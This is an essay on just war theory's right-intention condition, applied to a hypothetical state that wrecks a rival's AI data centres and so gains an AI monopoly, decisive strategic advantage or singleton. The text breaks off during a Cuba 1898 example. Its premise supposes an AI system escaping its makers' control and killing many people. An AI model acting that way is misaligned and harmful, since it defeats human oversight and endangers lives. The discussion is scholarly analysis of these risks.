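# Right intention when halting rivals also secures an AI monopoly

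## What right intention means and why an AI monopoly makes it hard to judge

Just war theory is a body of moral thought about when a political community may resort to force and how it may fight once it has. Christian theologians built most of it, from Augustine around the year 400 to the Spanish scholastics of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and lawyers and secular philosophers later took it over. Its adherents reject pacifism, and they also reject the idea that a state may do whatever serves it. War is an evil, on their view, but some evils are worse, so force is sometimes permissible and always needs a justification. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *The Ethics of War. Part II*, give the six conditions that most accounts place on the resort to war:

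- Just cause: some wrong or danger is grave enough to justify force.
- Legitimate authority: whoever starts the war has the standing to start it, which on the usual reading only states have.
- Right intention: those who use force do so for the sake of what justifies it, and not for gain, revenge or domination.
- Proportionality: the war does no harm out of proportion to the wrong it would put right.
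- Reasonable hope of success: the war stands a fair chance of achieving its aim.
- Last resort: nothing milder would work.

Philosophers now pay little attention to right intention. Seth Lazar, in *Just War Theory*, thinks it deserves the neglect because it belongs to an age when princes went to war and writers on the subject mainly advised the priests who heard their confessions. Of the traditional conditions he reviews, he thinks only proportionality and necessity are truly required. Begby and colleagues add that it is hard to say who is supposed to have the intention, because governments decide on war as large corporate bodies, and nobody has a convincing theory of what it means for such a body to intend one thing rather than another.

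Mixed motives hardly matter in many wars. If a country repels an invader, few people will care whether its president also hoped to win an election. Motives matter more when the protective act itself gives the protector power over everyone else, as halting a rival's work on AI could.

### A strike on a rival's data centres

Suppose that only two states are close to building AI far more capable than any that exists. One has good evidence that the other's next system will escape its makers' control and could kill a great many people. After talks fail, it sabotages the data centres that the other's system depends on, in a single night and with few casualties. The danger is gone, and the state that acted (the "intervener", which could also be a coalition or a company) is now the only one with advanced AI.

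Whether the intervener had a just cause is debatable, because it used preventive force, meaning force against a danger it expected but that was not yet imminent. Begby and colleagues report that most writers reluctantly accept a strike to stop an imminent attack, but find a war to keep a state from building up a threat much more doubtful. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that the people under attack must deserve it through some fault. A reckless AI programme might count as a fault, but a government that sincerely believed its system was safe could dispute that. If the intervener were a company, it would also lack legitimate authority on the usual reading. We can assume a just cause and legitimate authority here, because without them the war is already unjust and there is no need to ask about right intention.

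An intention is what an agent sets out to bring about, a motive is the further reason for wanting it, and a foreseen effect is something the agent knows will follow but does not act to produce. An intervener that is purely a protector intends to remove the danger by wrecking the data centres. Its motive is concern for the people who would have died, and it merely foresees that it will become the sole owner of advanced AI. A pure dominator also intends to wreck the data centres, but it does so to become the sole owner, and removing the danger is a welcome side effect. An intervener with mixed motives acts partly for the just cause and partly for its own advantage, and all three could give their saboteurs the same orders.

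One way to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees is to ask what it would count as failure. Suppose a third country turns out to have been nearly as far along, with systems that everyone agrees are safe. The protector's operation would still have succeeded, but the dominator's would have failed, and the dominator would have reason to halt that country too.

That works only if the protector thinks someone else's AI could be safe. The protector may sincerely believe that any advanced AI outside its own hands would eventually cause a catastrophe. Keeping everyone else from having advanced AI is then how it protects them, so it intends the monopoly, though with a good motive. Right intention therefore can't simply mean foreseeing the monopoly without aiming at it.

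The data-centre case differs from the ones philosophers usually discuss because ousting the competitor also removes the danger. In Begby and colleagues' standard example of a wrong intention, a state with a just cause uses it as a pretext for keeping its regional hegemony or ousting a competitor in the trade in natural resources. Right intention excludes those ends, which are unrelated to the cause. Begby and colleagues also accept an argument by the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim that a state with a just cause may pursue certain further aims that could not have justified the war by themselves. These aims, chiefly disarmament and deterrence, make it harder for the offender to offend again. Similarly, a court may not lock someone up merely to deter others, but it may consider deterrence when sentencing someone for a crime. If the intervener is one of only two states in the AI field,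 the lasting disarmament of its rival means a monopoly for itself, so an aim that right intention allows and one that it forbids describe the same outcome.

### Whether a bad intention makes the war unjust

Augustine, in a work against the Manichaean teacher Faustus, listed a lust for domination among the things people rightly condemn in war, along with cruelty and vengefulness. *The Law of War in Francisco Suárez* (Borges de Macedo, 2012) explains that he was defending Moses, who had gone to war in obedience to God's orders. The ethics of war was not really his subject there. Gratian, a monk who compiled church law around 1140, took this passage, like many others, out of its context, and later readers treated it as a general rule.

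In *War*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas required a just war to have the authority of a ruler, a just cause, and an upright intention to promote good and avoid evil. Everything here depends on his further claim that a "depraved intention" makes a war impermissible even if it has the right authority and a just cause. He quoted Augustine's list in support but did not explain how a ruler's wicked intention makes the war itself wrong, so the passage offers little to persuade someone who doubts that it does.

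Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) worked from Aquinas's text but altered this part of it. Daniel Schwartz considers him by far the most systematic of the three great scholastic writers on war, ahead of Aquinas and Francisco de Vitoria. Suárez kept the requirements of authority and just cause but replaced right intention with *debitus modus*, a proper manner of proceeding at the start of the war, during it and in victory (Latin text in Faraco 2025, *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War*). Borges de Macedo explains that because war consists of external acts, a good intention can show itself only in how the forces behave.

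Suárez denied that ambition or avarice could be a just cause of war, because every state could plead them and both sides would then be fighting justly, which he considered absurd. He also held that a ruler with a just cause can still sin against charity, for instance by demanding an indemnity that he does not need and that the loser can hardly pay. In the moral theology of the period, someone who offended against justice owed the victim repair, while someone who offended only against charity owed repentance. On Suárez's scheme, then, a bad motive seems to make a war unjust only if it leads to unjust conduct. Otherwise it is a failure of charity.

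Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, gives the plainest answer in *On the Unjust Causes of War*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise. He says that Alexander the Great used Persian wrongs against the Greeks as a pretext for seeking easy wealth and dominion. But he also considers a war that starts from a genuine right and in which another motive, such as the aggrandisement of a power, later becomes stronger. Such motives, "though blamable", do not make the war itself unjust or invalidate its conquests. The guilt stays with the people who have them. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui adopts the underlying distinction in *Of the causes of war*, separating the reasons that justify a war towards the enemy from the motives for waging it.

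Vitoria, writing before Suárez and Grotius, denied in *The Second Relectio* that a ruler's own advantage or the extension of an empire is a just cause for war. This can look like support for Aquinas here, but it concerns only causes. It condemns a war with no other justification and leaves open how to judge a war with a good cause and a greedy ruler.

Suppose that the intervener in the data-centre case is secretly a dominator. On Aquinas's view, it acted impermissibly, however many lives it saved. On Grotius's view, the strike was just but the intervener is blameworthy, so the rival has reason to think badly of it but no complaint about the strike itself. On Suárez's view, we would want to see what the intervener does next, particularly what it demands of the loser. Grotius's position is the tidiest of the three but also the most worrying here, because of its clause about conquests. If a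 bad motive leaves the gains of a just war intact, a dominator with a good enough cause may keep the monopoly it wanted all along. Grotius had territory in mind rather than an AI monopoly, but it is hard to see what in his account would take the monopoly away.

### Grynaviski's accounts

The political scientist Eric Grynaviski defends the requirement in *Intending war rightly* (2016) and sorts earlier versions of it into four.

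On the peace-directed account, a state intends war rightly if it fights for the sake of peace. Burlamaqui made it a condition of lawful war that the prince should aim at "a solid and lasting peace". This test is too easy for the intervener to pass, since a dominator also wants a lasting peace, with itself in charge. Augustine saw the problem and distinguished a rightly ordered peace from a perverse one built on pride. His distinction makes the test somewhat stricter, but the result then depends on whether we judge a world with a single owner of advanced AI to be rightly ordered.

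The pure account is much stricter, requiring that the just cause be the intervener's only motive. An intervener whose ministers looked forward to the monopoly even a little would fail this test, as probably every government would. Begby and colleagues quote Michael Walzer, an influential modern writer on just war, as saying that a pure moral will does not exist in political life. Under this account, a state would have to let a catastrophe happen if it could not help welcoming the side effects of preventing it.

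Walzer judges mixed motives by looking at what the intervener does. The mixed-motive account in general allows other motives as long as the just cause is really among them, so the intervener passes if fear of the rival's system truly moved it. This leaves open how much that fear must have contributed to the decision. A government might have worried about the danger for years but acted only when its advisers pointed out that it would also win the race. The danger was a real motive, but the prospect of winning determined when the government acted. People who accept mixed motives can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the government had the right intention.

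*Intending war rightly* distinguishes the mixed-motive account, which requires some motivational connection to the just cause, from the outcome-oriented account, which requires none. On the outcome-oriented account, it is enough that the strike stopped a rival's system that would have killed people. This appeals to anyone who doubts that a government's motives can be known. But just after the strike, most of the outcome is still to come, because the effects of an AI monopoly depend on how its owner uses it over years or decades. Anyone who wants a verdict sooner has to predict that use, and the natural way to predict it is to ask what the owner wants. Motive therefore still matters as evidence of the outcome, even though the account does not require any particular motive.

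Grynaviski thinks these accounts fail because they rest on private reason, meaning the reasons the intervener can give itself, when they should rest on reasons both sides could share. Under his alternative, the group the intervener sets out to help must be able to endorse the motives behind the intention, and the intervener must be able to endorse the opportunities its action opens to that group.

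A halt to dangerous AI protects nearly everyone, including the rival's citizens. They could endorse "we stopped this because it would have killed you", but hardly "and because we mean to stay ahead of you for good". They might accept something in between, such as a temporary lead whose benefits the intervener shares. The other half of the test, which concerns the opportunities the strike should open to the people it saves, is if anything more revealing. One of those opportunities is to build safe AI themselves one day. Whatever an intervener felt at the time of the strike, it does not have a right intention on this account if it cannot accept that prospect.

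This seems a real improvement, because it replaces a question about a government's private motives with one that foreigners can debate in public. But it doesn't show them which motives the government actually has, since an intervener can publish the motives everyone would endorse and keep the others secret.

### Monopoly, decisive advantage and singleton

How much the answer matters depends on how much power the intervener has gained. An AI monopoly is a position in which one actor alone has the most capable AI and can keep others from getting it. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger position, in which the holder's lead is large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no one can challenge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the last two terms. An AI monopoly need not bring a decisive strategic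 advantage, because other states may still have nuclear missiles. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it, in which case there would be no singleton. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world government would also count as a singleton.

Experts dispute whether anyone could get a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and much of the dispute is about speed. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might widen until nobody can close it. But the lead may shrink before its holder can do much with it if rivals can steal the software or rediscover the methods, or if it takes years to turn an AI's designs into factories and weapons. A forcible halt makes speed somewhat less important, because an intervener that has disabled its rivals' data centres can do so again if they start to catch up.

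*On the Unjust Causes of War* rejects the argument that a universal empire would be good for the world, which someone might also make for an AI monopoly in careful hands. Grotius doubted the benefits, because an empire, like a ship, can be too big to steer. He added that even real benefits would give nobody a right to rule, which could come only from treaty or conquest. But he also held that bad motives leave a conquest valid, so his reply is less reassuring than it first sounds.

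After an ordinary war of ambition, other states can still resist the victor if they have misjudged it. If an intervener gains a decisive strategic advantage, other states lose that chance, so they would want to know its aims beforehand or, failing that, very soon afterwards.

### How little the halt reveals

What could an outside observer learn from the strike itself? Some invented numbers are useful here. Let the observer begin with even odds that the intervener is a protector or a dominator. A protector in this position would halt the rival with probability 0.9, since it might hesitate over casualties or hold out for a treaty. A dominator would do so with probability 0.95. It has the same danger to fear, and a prize to win as well. The observer sees the halt and updates by Bayes' rule. The probability that the intervener is a protector is now

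(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.925 ≈ 0.49.

So an act that may have saved millions of lives makes the observer about one percentage point more suspicious. The shift is small because protectors and dominators are almost equally likely to act, and only the ratio of those two probabilities matters. Restraint would have been stronger evidence. On these numbers protectors hold back 10% of the time and dominators 5%, so holding back would have raised the probability that the actor is a protector to about 67%. But restraint leaves the danger in place, and we can hardly expect a protector to prove its good faith by letting the catastrophe happen.

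Suppose that after the halt the intervener can also let foreign inspectors hold a switch that turns off its own data centres. If protectors do this 80% of the time and dominators 20%, an observer who starts from even odds and sees the switch handed over should now put the chance that the intervener is a protector at 80%. Starting from the 49% reached after the halt, the result is 79%. An observer who started at only 10% ends up at 31%.

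The weak point is the assumption that only 20% of dominators would perform the act. If dominators learn that observers are watching for it, more of them will perform it, and if their share rises to 60%, the act raises even odds only to 57%. The share stays low only if dominators would lose more by performing the act than they would gain from the deception. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal, because it reveals an actor's aims by being too damaging for an actor with other aims to perform. The calculation also assumes that every intervener is purely one type or the other. A government with mixed motives would probably halt the rival too and might or might not hand over the switch, and this kind of calculation can't measure the relative weight of its motives.

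Intentions also change. Grotius noted that a war can begin justly and the intentions of those waging it can go bad during the fighting. A state that halted its rival out of honest fear might find after a year that it liked having a monopoly. Even an observer who knew exactly what the state intended on the night of the strike would have to reassess its intentions later.

A binding commitment, meaning a promise that its maker cannot break without serious loss or cannot break at all, would help in two ways. Few dominators would make one, so making one is evidence that the maker is a protector. It would also restrain a dominator, including a protector that later became one, so others would depend less on that evidence. But nobody else can force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its word.

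Any actual intervention therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the intervener's intention affects the permissibility of its action at all, which some philosophers deny. The second is whether, if it does, anyone outside the government could know what that intention was.

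## An imagined state that stops a genocide for cheap oil

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues in *Ethics for Enemies* (2011) that a state can go to war for a bad reason and still do nothing wrong. In her main example, Germany launches a genocidal war against Norway, and an imaginary country called Weden goes to war against Germany and defeats it. Weden's leaders know from the start that they will stop the genocide, but they do not care about the Norwegians. They want cheap oil that they could not otherwise get. The genocide matters to them only as a pretext. Without it they would not have attacked, because other states would have punished them for an unprovoked war.

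Two Harvard law professors, Blum and Goldberg (2014), in *War for the Wrong Reasons*, set out the conditions on which Kamm calls such a war permissible:

- Starting the war and fighting it properly will achieve a goal that would be a just cause.
- The state knows this.
- The state acts only on condition that the war will achieve that goal.

She adds that Weden may not kill civilians in any other way, or to any greater degree, than a well-intentioned state would as a side effect of fighting properly. This limit matters because in another version of the case Weden's leaders want the war as a chance to kill certain civilians. On her view, even that war can be permissible if the army keeps to this limit.

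Kamm does not admire Weden. She separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person doing it is virtuous, and she accepts that perhaps nobody owes Weden gratitude. In her view, Weden's leaders are greedy but did something they were allowed to do.

If the war were impermissible, Weden's leaders ought not to have fought it, and the Norwegians would have died. An opponent can answer that the leaders ought to have fought for a better reason. But people can't choose their motives the way they choose whether to send an army, and a cabinet needs to know whether it may send one. Enoch (2006), in *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*, makes the same point with a runaway trolley. Suppose it is permissible to divert the trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Enoch thinks a man who diverts it because he hates the one still acts permissibly, although he may be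 as blameworthy as a murderer.

### Aims and conditions

Kamm's third condition depends on a distinction between the aim of an action and a condition of it. Enoch explains it with a car. He buys one to get to work and to drive his daughter to kindergarten, and he would not have bought it at a much higher price. The low price was a condition of the purchase, not an aim, because he did not buy the car in order to pay a low price. It was also more than a side effect, because it helped to bring about the purchase.

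Enoch finds a possible real example in a speech Tony Blair gave in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. Blair said the moral case for removing Saddam Hussein was not the reason for acting, but was the reason Britain could act with a clear conscience. On one reading, Britain aimed to deal with the weapons it believed Iraq had, but would not have gone to war for that aim unless it also expected to do Iraqis some good.

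In Weden's case it is less clear that the rescue is only a condition. Suppose the leaders expect grateful Norwegians to sell them the oil. Ending the genocide is then a means of getting it, so the leaders intend to end the genocide just as they intend to move their troops. They have a good intention and a bad motive, whereas leaders who merely use the genocide as cover have the same bad motive without the good intention. But the leaders care equally little about the Norwegians in both versions, and it would be odd if the justice of the war depended on whether their plan relied on gratitude. If right intention means fighting for the sake of the just cause, it has to cover motives as well as intentions.

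### What the counterfactual test can tell apart

A state passes the counterfactual test if it would not have acted without the just cause. Weden passes because it would have stayed at home. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, considers how such a test might help decide whether an act was genocidal in intent when defensive military action was also involved. For the strike on the rival's data centres, the question is whether the intervener would still have wrecked them if it had known that the rival's system was safe.

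Blum and Goldberg discuss a second imaginary country of Kamm's, Sweden, which shows how much the test leaves out. Sweden goes to war to stop the genocide, but only because cheap oil will help pay for the war. Like Weden, it would have stayed at home if either the genocide or the oil had been missing. Kamm seems to regard both wars as permissible in the same way, but Blum and Goldberg think Sweden is sincerely looking for a way to do the right thing, while Weden is looking for an excuse.

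We can tell the two countries apart by imagining that each gets the oil for free. Sweden would still fight, since it could now afford to, but Weden would have no reason to. This works because a country can have the oil while the genocide continues. We can hardly run the same test with an AI monopoly. If the intervener already had one, its rival would no longer have the advanced system that made it dangerous, so there would be little left to rescue anyone from. We can only use the original counterfactual test, which imagines that the danger is gone but the rival is still in the race.

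That test can also condemn a state that doesn't deserve it. Suppose a cabinet orders the strike because it fears the rival's system. Unknown to the prime minister, the trade minister had been planning to propose the same strike for commercial reasons and would have won the vote. The government fails the test because it would have acted even without the danger, although the commercial motive played no part in its actual decision.

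### Why a state wants a just cause

Thomas Hurka, in *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War*, accepts the weaker requirement, under which a state need not aim at the just cause as long as it would not fight without one. But he thinks Kamm is wrong to place no limits on why a state makes the just cause a condition for fighting.

An example from Enoch illustrates what such a limit might do. Dave hates Bob and wants him dead, but would never murder him, because murder is wrong. One morning Dave sees Bob about to commit a serious, unjustified assault on Andy. Dave doesn't care about Andy, but he takes the opportunity to kill Bob, which saves Andy. Enoch thinks Dave is less blameworthy than someone who would have killed Bob anyway, and perhaps not blameworthy for the killing at all, because morality constrained what he did.

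Dave and Weden both wait for a just cause, but Dave waits because he thinks killing without one would be wrong, while Weden waits to avoid getting into trouble. A natural limit would permit Dave to act but not Weden. One can object that this difference doesn't matter to the people rescued, so it is a matter of virtue. That seems right about the rescue itself but is less convincing about what happens next, because Weden's restraint lasts only as long as other states can punish it.

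In the AI case, an intervener might hold back from attacking a harmless programme because it thinks the attack would be wrong, or only because its allies would impose sanctions. Both kinds of intervener behave alike before the strike. If the strike gives the intervener a decisive strategic advantage, sanctions no longer deter it, and the second kind loses its only reason for restraint. So even someone who agrees with Kamm about the strike has good reason to ask why the intervener waited until a programme was dangerous.

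Steinhoff (2014), in *Just Cause and ‘Right Intention’*, draws on the law of self-defence to reach a view close to Kamm's. German legal scholars disagree about whether a defender must act with the aim of defending someone. The leading commentaries hold that it is enough to know that the conditions for justified self-defence are met. Steinhoff similarly argues that leaders who go to war must know that the war meets the conditions that justify it, and must respect those conditions, but need not care about the good they are doing. A state that stops a genocide simply to increase its own power therefore acts justly if it respects those conditions, but not if it would have intervened even had they not been met.

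Steinhoff tests this with a case in which Christine shoots Anna dead just as Anna is about to attack Bela. In one version, Christine believes that the attack would cause only five seconds of slight pain and that a push would stop it. In fact, the attack would have been lethal and only the shot could prevent it. Her goal of stopping an unjust attack was good, but Steinhoff thinks she attempted murder and was lucky that the shot turned out to be necessary. In another version, she knows all the facts but shoots because she has always wanted to shoot somebody in the head. Here he thinks she is justified. In the last version, she is a contract killer hired to stop Anna from testifying, and she notices as she draws her gun that Anna is about to kill someone. She is not justified, because she would have fired anyway.

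The first version is a good reason to require knowledge as well as a good aim. A government that struck a rival's data centres on a hunch, thinking the danger slight, would not be justified just because the danger turned out to be enormous. The contract killer is a harder case. Steinhoff says that when a state would have invaded anyway, others need not try to stop it from ending a genocide, but they may condemn it and could punish its leaders for attempted aggression. That is a sensible way to treat an ordinary aggressor, but it offers little against an intervener that has just made itself too strong for anyone to punish.

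It is also unclear how Steinhoff should treat Weden. Weden's compliance is not a coincidence, since it would not have fought without the genocide. But it complies out of fear of other states, which is a poor sort of respect for the rules. If respect requires more than fear, Steinhoff needs something like Hurka's limit as well.

### Tennis rivals and the law of pretexts

Blum and Goldberg turn to criminal and tort law. In their example, Roger hates Rafa because Rafa always beats him at tennis. One evening he comes across Rafa assaulting a stranger, with nobody else near enough to help. Roger doesn't care about the stranger, but he sees a chance to cripple his rival and slams a plank into Rafa's ankle. He reasonably believes that the blow is necessary to protect the stranger, and he would not have struck without that excuse.

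In American law, a person may injure an attacker to protect somebody else if he reasonably believes he must and uses no more force than the threat warrants. Blum and Goldberg know of no statute or decision that settles whether this privilege covers Roger, and prosecutors and jurors would probably have to decide. If it does cover him, it presumably also covers a Roger who would have attacked Rafa that evening even if there had been no stranger to save. Kamm might well condemn that second Roger.

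One reason for such leniency is that courts may be unable to apply the counterfactual test. Jurors often infer what a defendant believed, but Blum and Goldberg doubt that they could reliably infer whether he would have used force without a good reason to use as a pretext, especially when strangers act on the spur of the moment. Judges may also not want to discourage rescuers by examining their motives too closely. If so, the law would permit some morally wrong acts, and an acquittal for Roger would not show that he acted well.

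The evidence about a government's intentions may be better than the evidence about Roger's, because sabotaging a foreign data centre takes planning. Planners write memoranda, lawyers give opinions, and somebody asks what the operation is for. Blum and Goldberg accept that it is hard to combine the intentions of many officials, or of several allied states, but they do not think it impossible, and they note that international lawyers inquire into states' intentions in other matters. But the best records of an intervener's reasons would be in its own archives, which it would not open if it had something to hide.

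Courts are stricter with people who create their own excuse. In Texas, someone who provokes an attack to create a pretext for killing the attacker forfeits the right of self-defence. Blum and Goldberg concede that Weden only took advantage of a genocide it had not caused. An AI intervener could be less innocent. Suppose it rejects every proposal for joint safety standards and announces that it will not slow down, hoping that its rival will cut corners to keep up. The rival does, its system becomes dangerous, and the intervener strikes. The danger is real and the strike may still be necessary, but the intervener helped create the danger so that it could strike. Its position would be better if it had foreseen that its rival might grow careless but had not intended this, since the law is most consistently strict with provocation meant as a pretext.

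Blum and Goldberg see a three-step structure behind the rule on provocation. A general duty forbids injuring people, a privilege excuses some injuries, and a person who abuses the privilege loses it. They give the example of a professor who writes a reference for a former student. If she writes in good faith that he has a drinking problem and is mistaken, the law will probably protect her. If she invents the drinking problem out of malice, she loses that protection, even if she knows he is unqualified and would not have lied if he were qualified. The professor has abused her position even though the employer was right not to hire him. On this view, Weden abuses the privilege of defending others, while Sweden does not.

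International law gives less support to this view. The UN Charter does not require right intention. Blum and Goldberg think its drafters cared more about keeping the peace than about doing justice, and wanted a state under attack to be free to fight back whatever its reasons. So even if the Charter allowed a war like Weden's, that would hardly support Kamm. Blum and Goldberg's own argument from private law has a similar weakness, as they partly admit, because it assumes that rules about privileges express a moral view and are not just convenient for courts. But it does explain something Kamm's account leaves out. Someone who injures others has to justify doing so, and it seems fair to require a justification he actually relied on.

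### Requiring a good motive, or dropping the condition

In 2016, the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins examined two readings of the right intention condition. On the first reading, a state has a right intention if it plans to follow the principles of just war while it pursues its just cause. They think this adds nothing, because the requirement of a reasonable chance of success already covers it. On the second reading, the motives that explain why the state went to war must be of the right kind. This makes the condition a serious further obstacle to justifying a war, and Weden plainly fails to meet it. With B. J. Strawser, they had also defended the claim that a decision to go to war is just only if those who make it do so for the right reasons, however much good it does.

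Purves and Jenkins also warn that the second reading may lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a government halts a dangerous AI programme to protect its citizens. It wants to protect them because it wants to be re-elected, and it wants to be re-elected because it believes its opponents would ruin the country. Its motive looks good, then selfish, then good again as each further reason is added. Anyone who thinks the justice of a war depends on its motive must say where to stop asking for further motives, and why.

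*Deploying Racist Soldiers* rejects the claim about right reasons because, it argues, the claim confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. The paper holds that reasons matter in practice because they affect how people behave, but that only outcomes matter in principle. Greg Janzen (2016) argues in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition as an Element of Jus ad Bellum*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics* as Purves and Jenkins's article, that the condition should be dropped because it adds nothing essential to our assessment of whether a war is just.

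Steinhoff (2018), in *Right Intention*, replies to all three philosophers that a knowledge requirement is indispensable, because proportionality and prospects of success cannot guide action properly without it. The Christine who expected a slight attack shows why he might think so. Her shot was proportionate and it succeeded, so a rule concerned only with those two things would permit it. But a knowledge requirement is much weaker than what Augustine and Aquinas wanted, since someone who fights to dominate others can know every relevant fact.

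Enoch also asks why a state's "intention" should have moral weight, even if we could find out what it was, when a government's decision is a product of votes, bargains and procedures. It makes little sense to admire a ministry's good will when things turn out badly, though it makes some sense to admire a person's. A government has to answer for all the consequences it can foresee, whereas a private person may perhaps look to his own conduct and leave the rest to fate.

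Enoch's point seems to be a strong objection to the idea that a bad motive alone could make a rescue wrong. It also makes the judgment of a rescue depend more on its consequences. Stopping a genocide for oil has several kinds of consequences, so someone has to decide which of them count.

### Which benefits may weigh against the harm

Hurka argues in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) that the only goods that count towards a war's proportionality are those contained in its just causes. If a war would lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, that benefit cannot help to justify killing. Neither can faster scientific progress, or the pleasure that soldiers tired of training would get from combat.

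The aim of disarming an aggressor helps justify a war only if the state going to war already has another sufficient cause. Hurka therefore thinks Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because possible future aggression is not enough to justify an attack. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming it became a legitimate aim.

Preventing economic losses can sometimes count in favour of a war too. A country that stops exporting its own oil exercises a legal right, so avoiding the resulting slump does not count. If Iraq had seized the oilfields of both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and shut them down, the slump would have come from an unjust invasion, so preventing the slump would have counted. On that reasoning, an intervener cannot count the profits its companies would have lost to a rival's better products, because the rival is entitled to make them.

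Hurka limits which benefits count in a war's favour but not which harms count against it, so economic damage counts even though economic gains do not. The harms of a monopoly therefore count against the data-centre strike even if the intervener never wanted them. Other countries may end up depending on the intervener's AI systems for their medicine and defence, and paying whatever it asks. Hurka considers discounting harms that result from somebody else's wrongful choice, such as the deaths of enemy suicide bombers, but an intervener could hardly claim that discount for its own later abuse of the monopoly.

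*Proportionality and Just Cause* (McMahan 2014) gives a more complicated answer, which starts with who suffers the harm. People are liable to harm, meaning that harming them does not wrong them, if they are responsible for a wrongful threat and harming them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. Narrow proportionality limits what one may do to such people, while wide proportionality limits the harm to everyone else, including bystanders. One may harm bystanders only to prevent something much worse.

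In the narrow calculation, McMahan counts only the prevention of the wrong for which the person harmed is responsible. A reckless engineer at the rival's laboratory might be liable to some harm because his system could kill people. He is not liable to being harmed for the intervener's enrichment, since he has done nothing wrong by failing to enrich it. In the wide calculation, McMahan counts more benefits than Hurka does. He thinks that if American entry into the Second World War had impoverished some Americans and brought much larger gains to others, the gains could have outweighed the losses. The same could be true of gains and losses among British civilians.

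Suppose the strike kills ten cleaners and night guards who had no responsibility for the danger, costs the rival's economy $200 billion, and brings the intervener $500 billion in monopoly profits. On Hurka's view, the deaths and the $200 billion count against the strike, the lives it saves count in its favour, and the $500 billion doesn't count. McMahan allows economic gains to offset economic losses, but that doesn't show that money could offset the ten deaths. Whether it could offset the $200 billion depends on who gets it, because he treats this as a question of justice in distributing benefits and harms. He thinks it obvious that an unjust aggressor's gains cannot outweigh its victims' losses. A just intervener is in a better position, but the profits it keeps still seem a poor justification to offer the people who bore the losses. If it spent $300 billion of its profits on the rival's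 citizens, it could at least say that they were not worse off overall.

On McMahan's view, monopoly profits could help justify the strike to the extent that the intervener gives them away. The profits it keeps do the least to justify it, and they are also the ones that tempt an intervener seeking domination.

Lives saved by accident are a harder case than money. Kamm imagines a just war in which killing 1,000 enemy civilians as a side effect would be proportionate (the number is illustrative), but victory requires killing 1,100. The war would also happen to save 2,000 other civilians on the enemy's side. She is inclined to permit it, provided that saving the 2,000 is a condition of fighting and not an aim. If the army could win while killing only 1,000, she would not let it kill another 100 to save the 2,000. McMahan doubts that a benefit should count for less because somebody intended it.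 If anything, he would expect it to count for more. He also thinks that saving 2,000 people might be enough on its own to justify the extra 100 deaths, since the difference is so large.

A similar dispute concerns how far an intervener may go once it has struck. Suppose wrecking the data centres ends the immediate danger, and also bombing the rival's chip factories would keep the rival out of advanced AI for ten years but kill 30 more people. Kamm counts disarmament in a war's favour only if it follows from harm that the original just cause already required, so she would not let it justify the 30 deaths. Hurka thinks disarmament can justify additional harm. His view is plausible for an army that has beaten an invader and wants to prevent another invasion. In the AI case, it also gives a dominator a respectable reason to bomb the factories, which would turn its short lead into a long one.

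### Two interveners with the same plan

Suppose two governments, in separate imagined worlds, carry out the same strike on the same data centres, and both want the monopoly. The first would have left its rival alone if the system had been safe. The second had already ordered the strike when its scientists reported the danger, and would have gone ahead even if they had reported none. The table gives the verdict each view seems to imply, assuming the danger was real, both governments knew of it before they struck, and the strike was proportionate.

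| View | Acted only because the danger was real | Would have acted regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Kamm | Permissible | Fails her third condition |
| Hurka | Depends on why it waited for a danger | Impermissible |
| Steinhoff | Justified if it respected the conditions | Unjustified, though others need not stop it |
| Blum and Goldberg | Suspect if the danger was only an excuse | Suspect for the same reason |
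| Purves and Jenkins's motive reading | Unjust, because it wanted the monopoly | Unjust |
| Enoch | Permissible | Permissible, but more blameworthy |
| Janzen | Just if it meets the other conditions | The same |

The philosophers disagree about the first government mainly because they have different views of what a verdict is for. Kamm and Enoch seem to be right if its purpose is to help a cabinet decide whether to order the strike, since a motive requirement would make the cabinet let people die because it was looking forward to the profits. Blum and Goldberg have the better approach if the verdict is meant to guide how everyone else treats the intervener afterwards. A person who abuses a privilege has to answer for the damage. By analogy, an intervener that used the danger as an excuse might owe its rival compensation for the data centres, even though it was right to destroy them.

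The second government is easier to condemn but harder to identify. A dated document could expose it, because its order came before the scientists' report. But a government that expected an inquiry would wait for the report before signing anything, and would look exactly like the first.

The first government's position also becomes harder to defend over time. Steinhoff points out that a state cannot be justified in continuing a war once it no longer has a just cause. The same reasoning applies to an intervener that continues to use or threaten force to keep others out of advanced AI. Suppose that after three years engineers learn to build such systems safely, and the former rival asks to start again. The first government wanted the monopoly all along but struck only because the danger was real, so the monopoly is now its only reason to refuse.

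## Cuba in 1898: a war fought with a promise not to annex

A government that expects others to suspect it of fighting for gain can try to renounce that gain before the war. The United States Congress did this in April 1898, when it authorised a war to free Cuba from Spain and promised in the same resolution not to keep the island.

Cuban insurgents had been fighting for independence since 1895. To cut them off from the peasants who supported them, the Spanish commander, General Weyler, ordered country people into garrisoned towns within eight days and declared that anyone who stayed outside would count as a rebel. Walzer (1977) says in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the Spaniards cared so little for the health of these people that thousands suffered and died. The House of Representatives put the number who had starved at more than 200,000.

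Americans therefore had a humanitarian reason to intervene, but they also had other reasons. Some had invested in Cuban sugar, and the island lay near the sea approaches to Panama, where expansionists wanted a canal.

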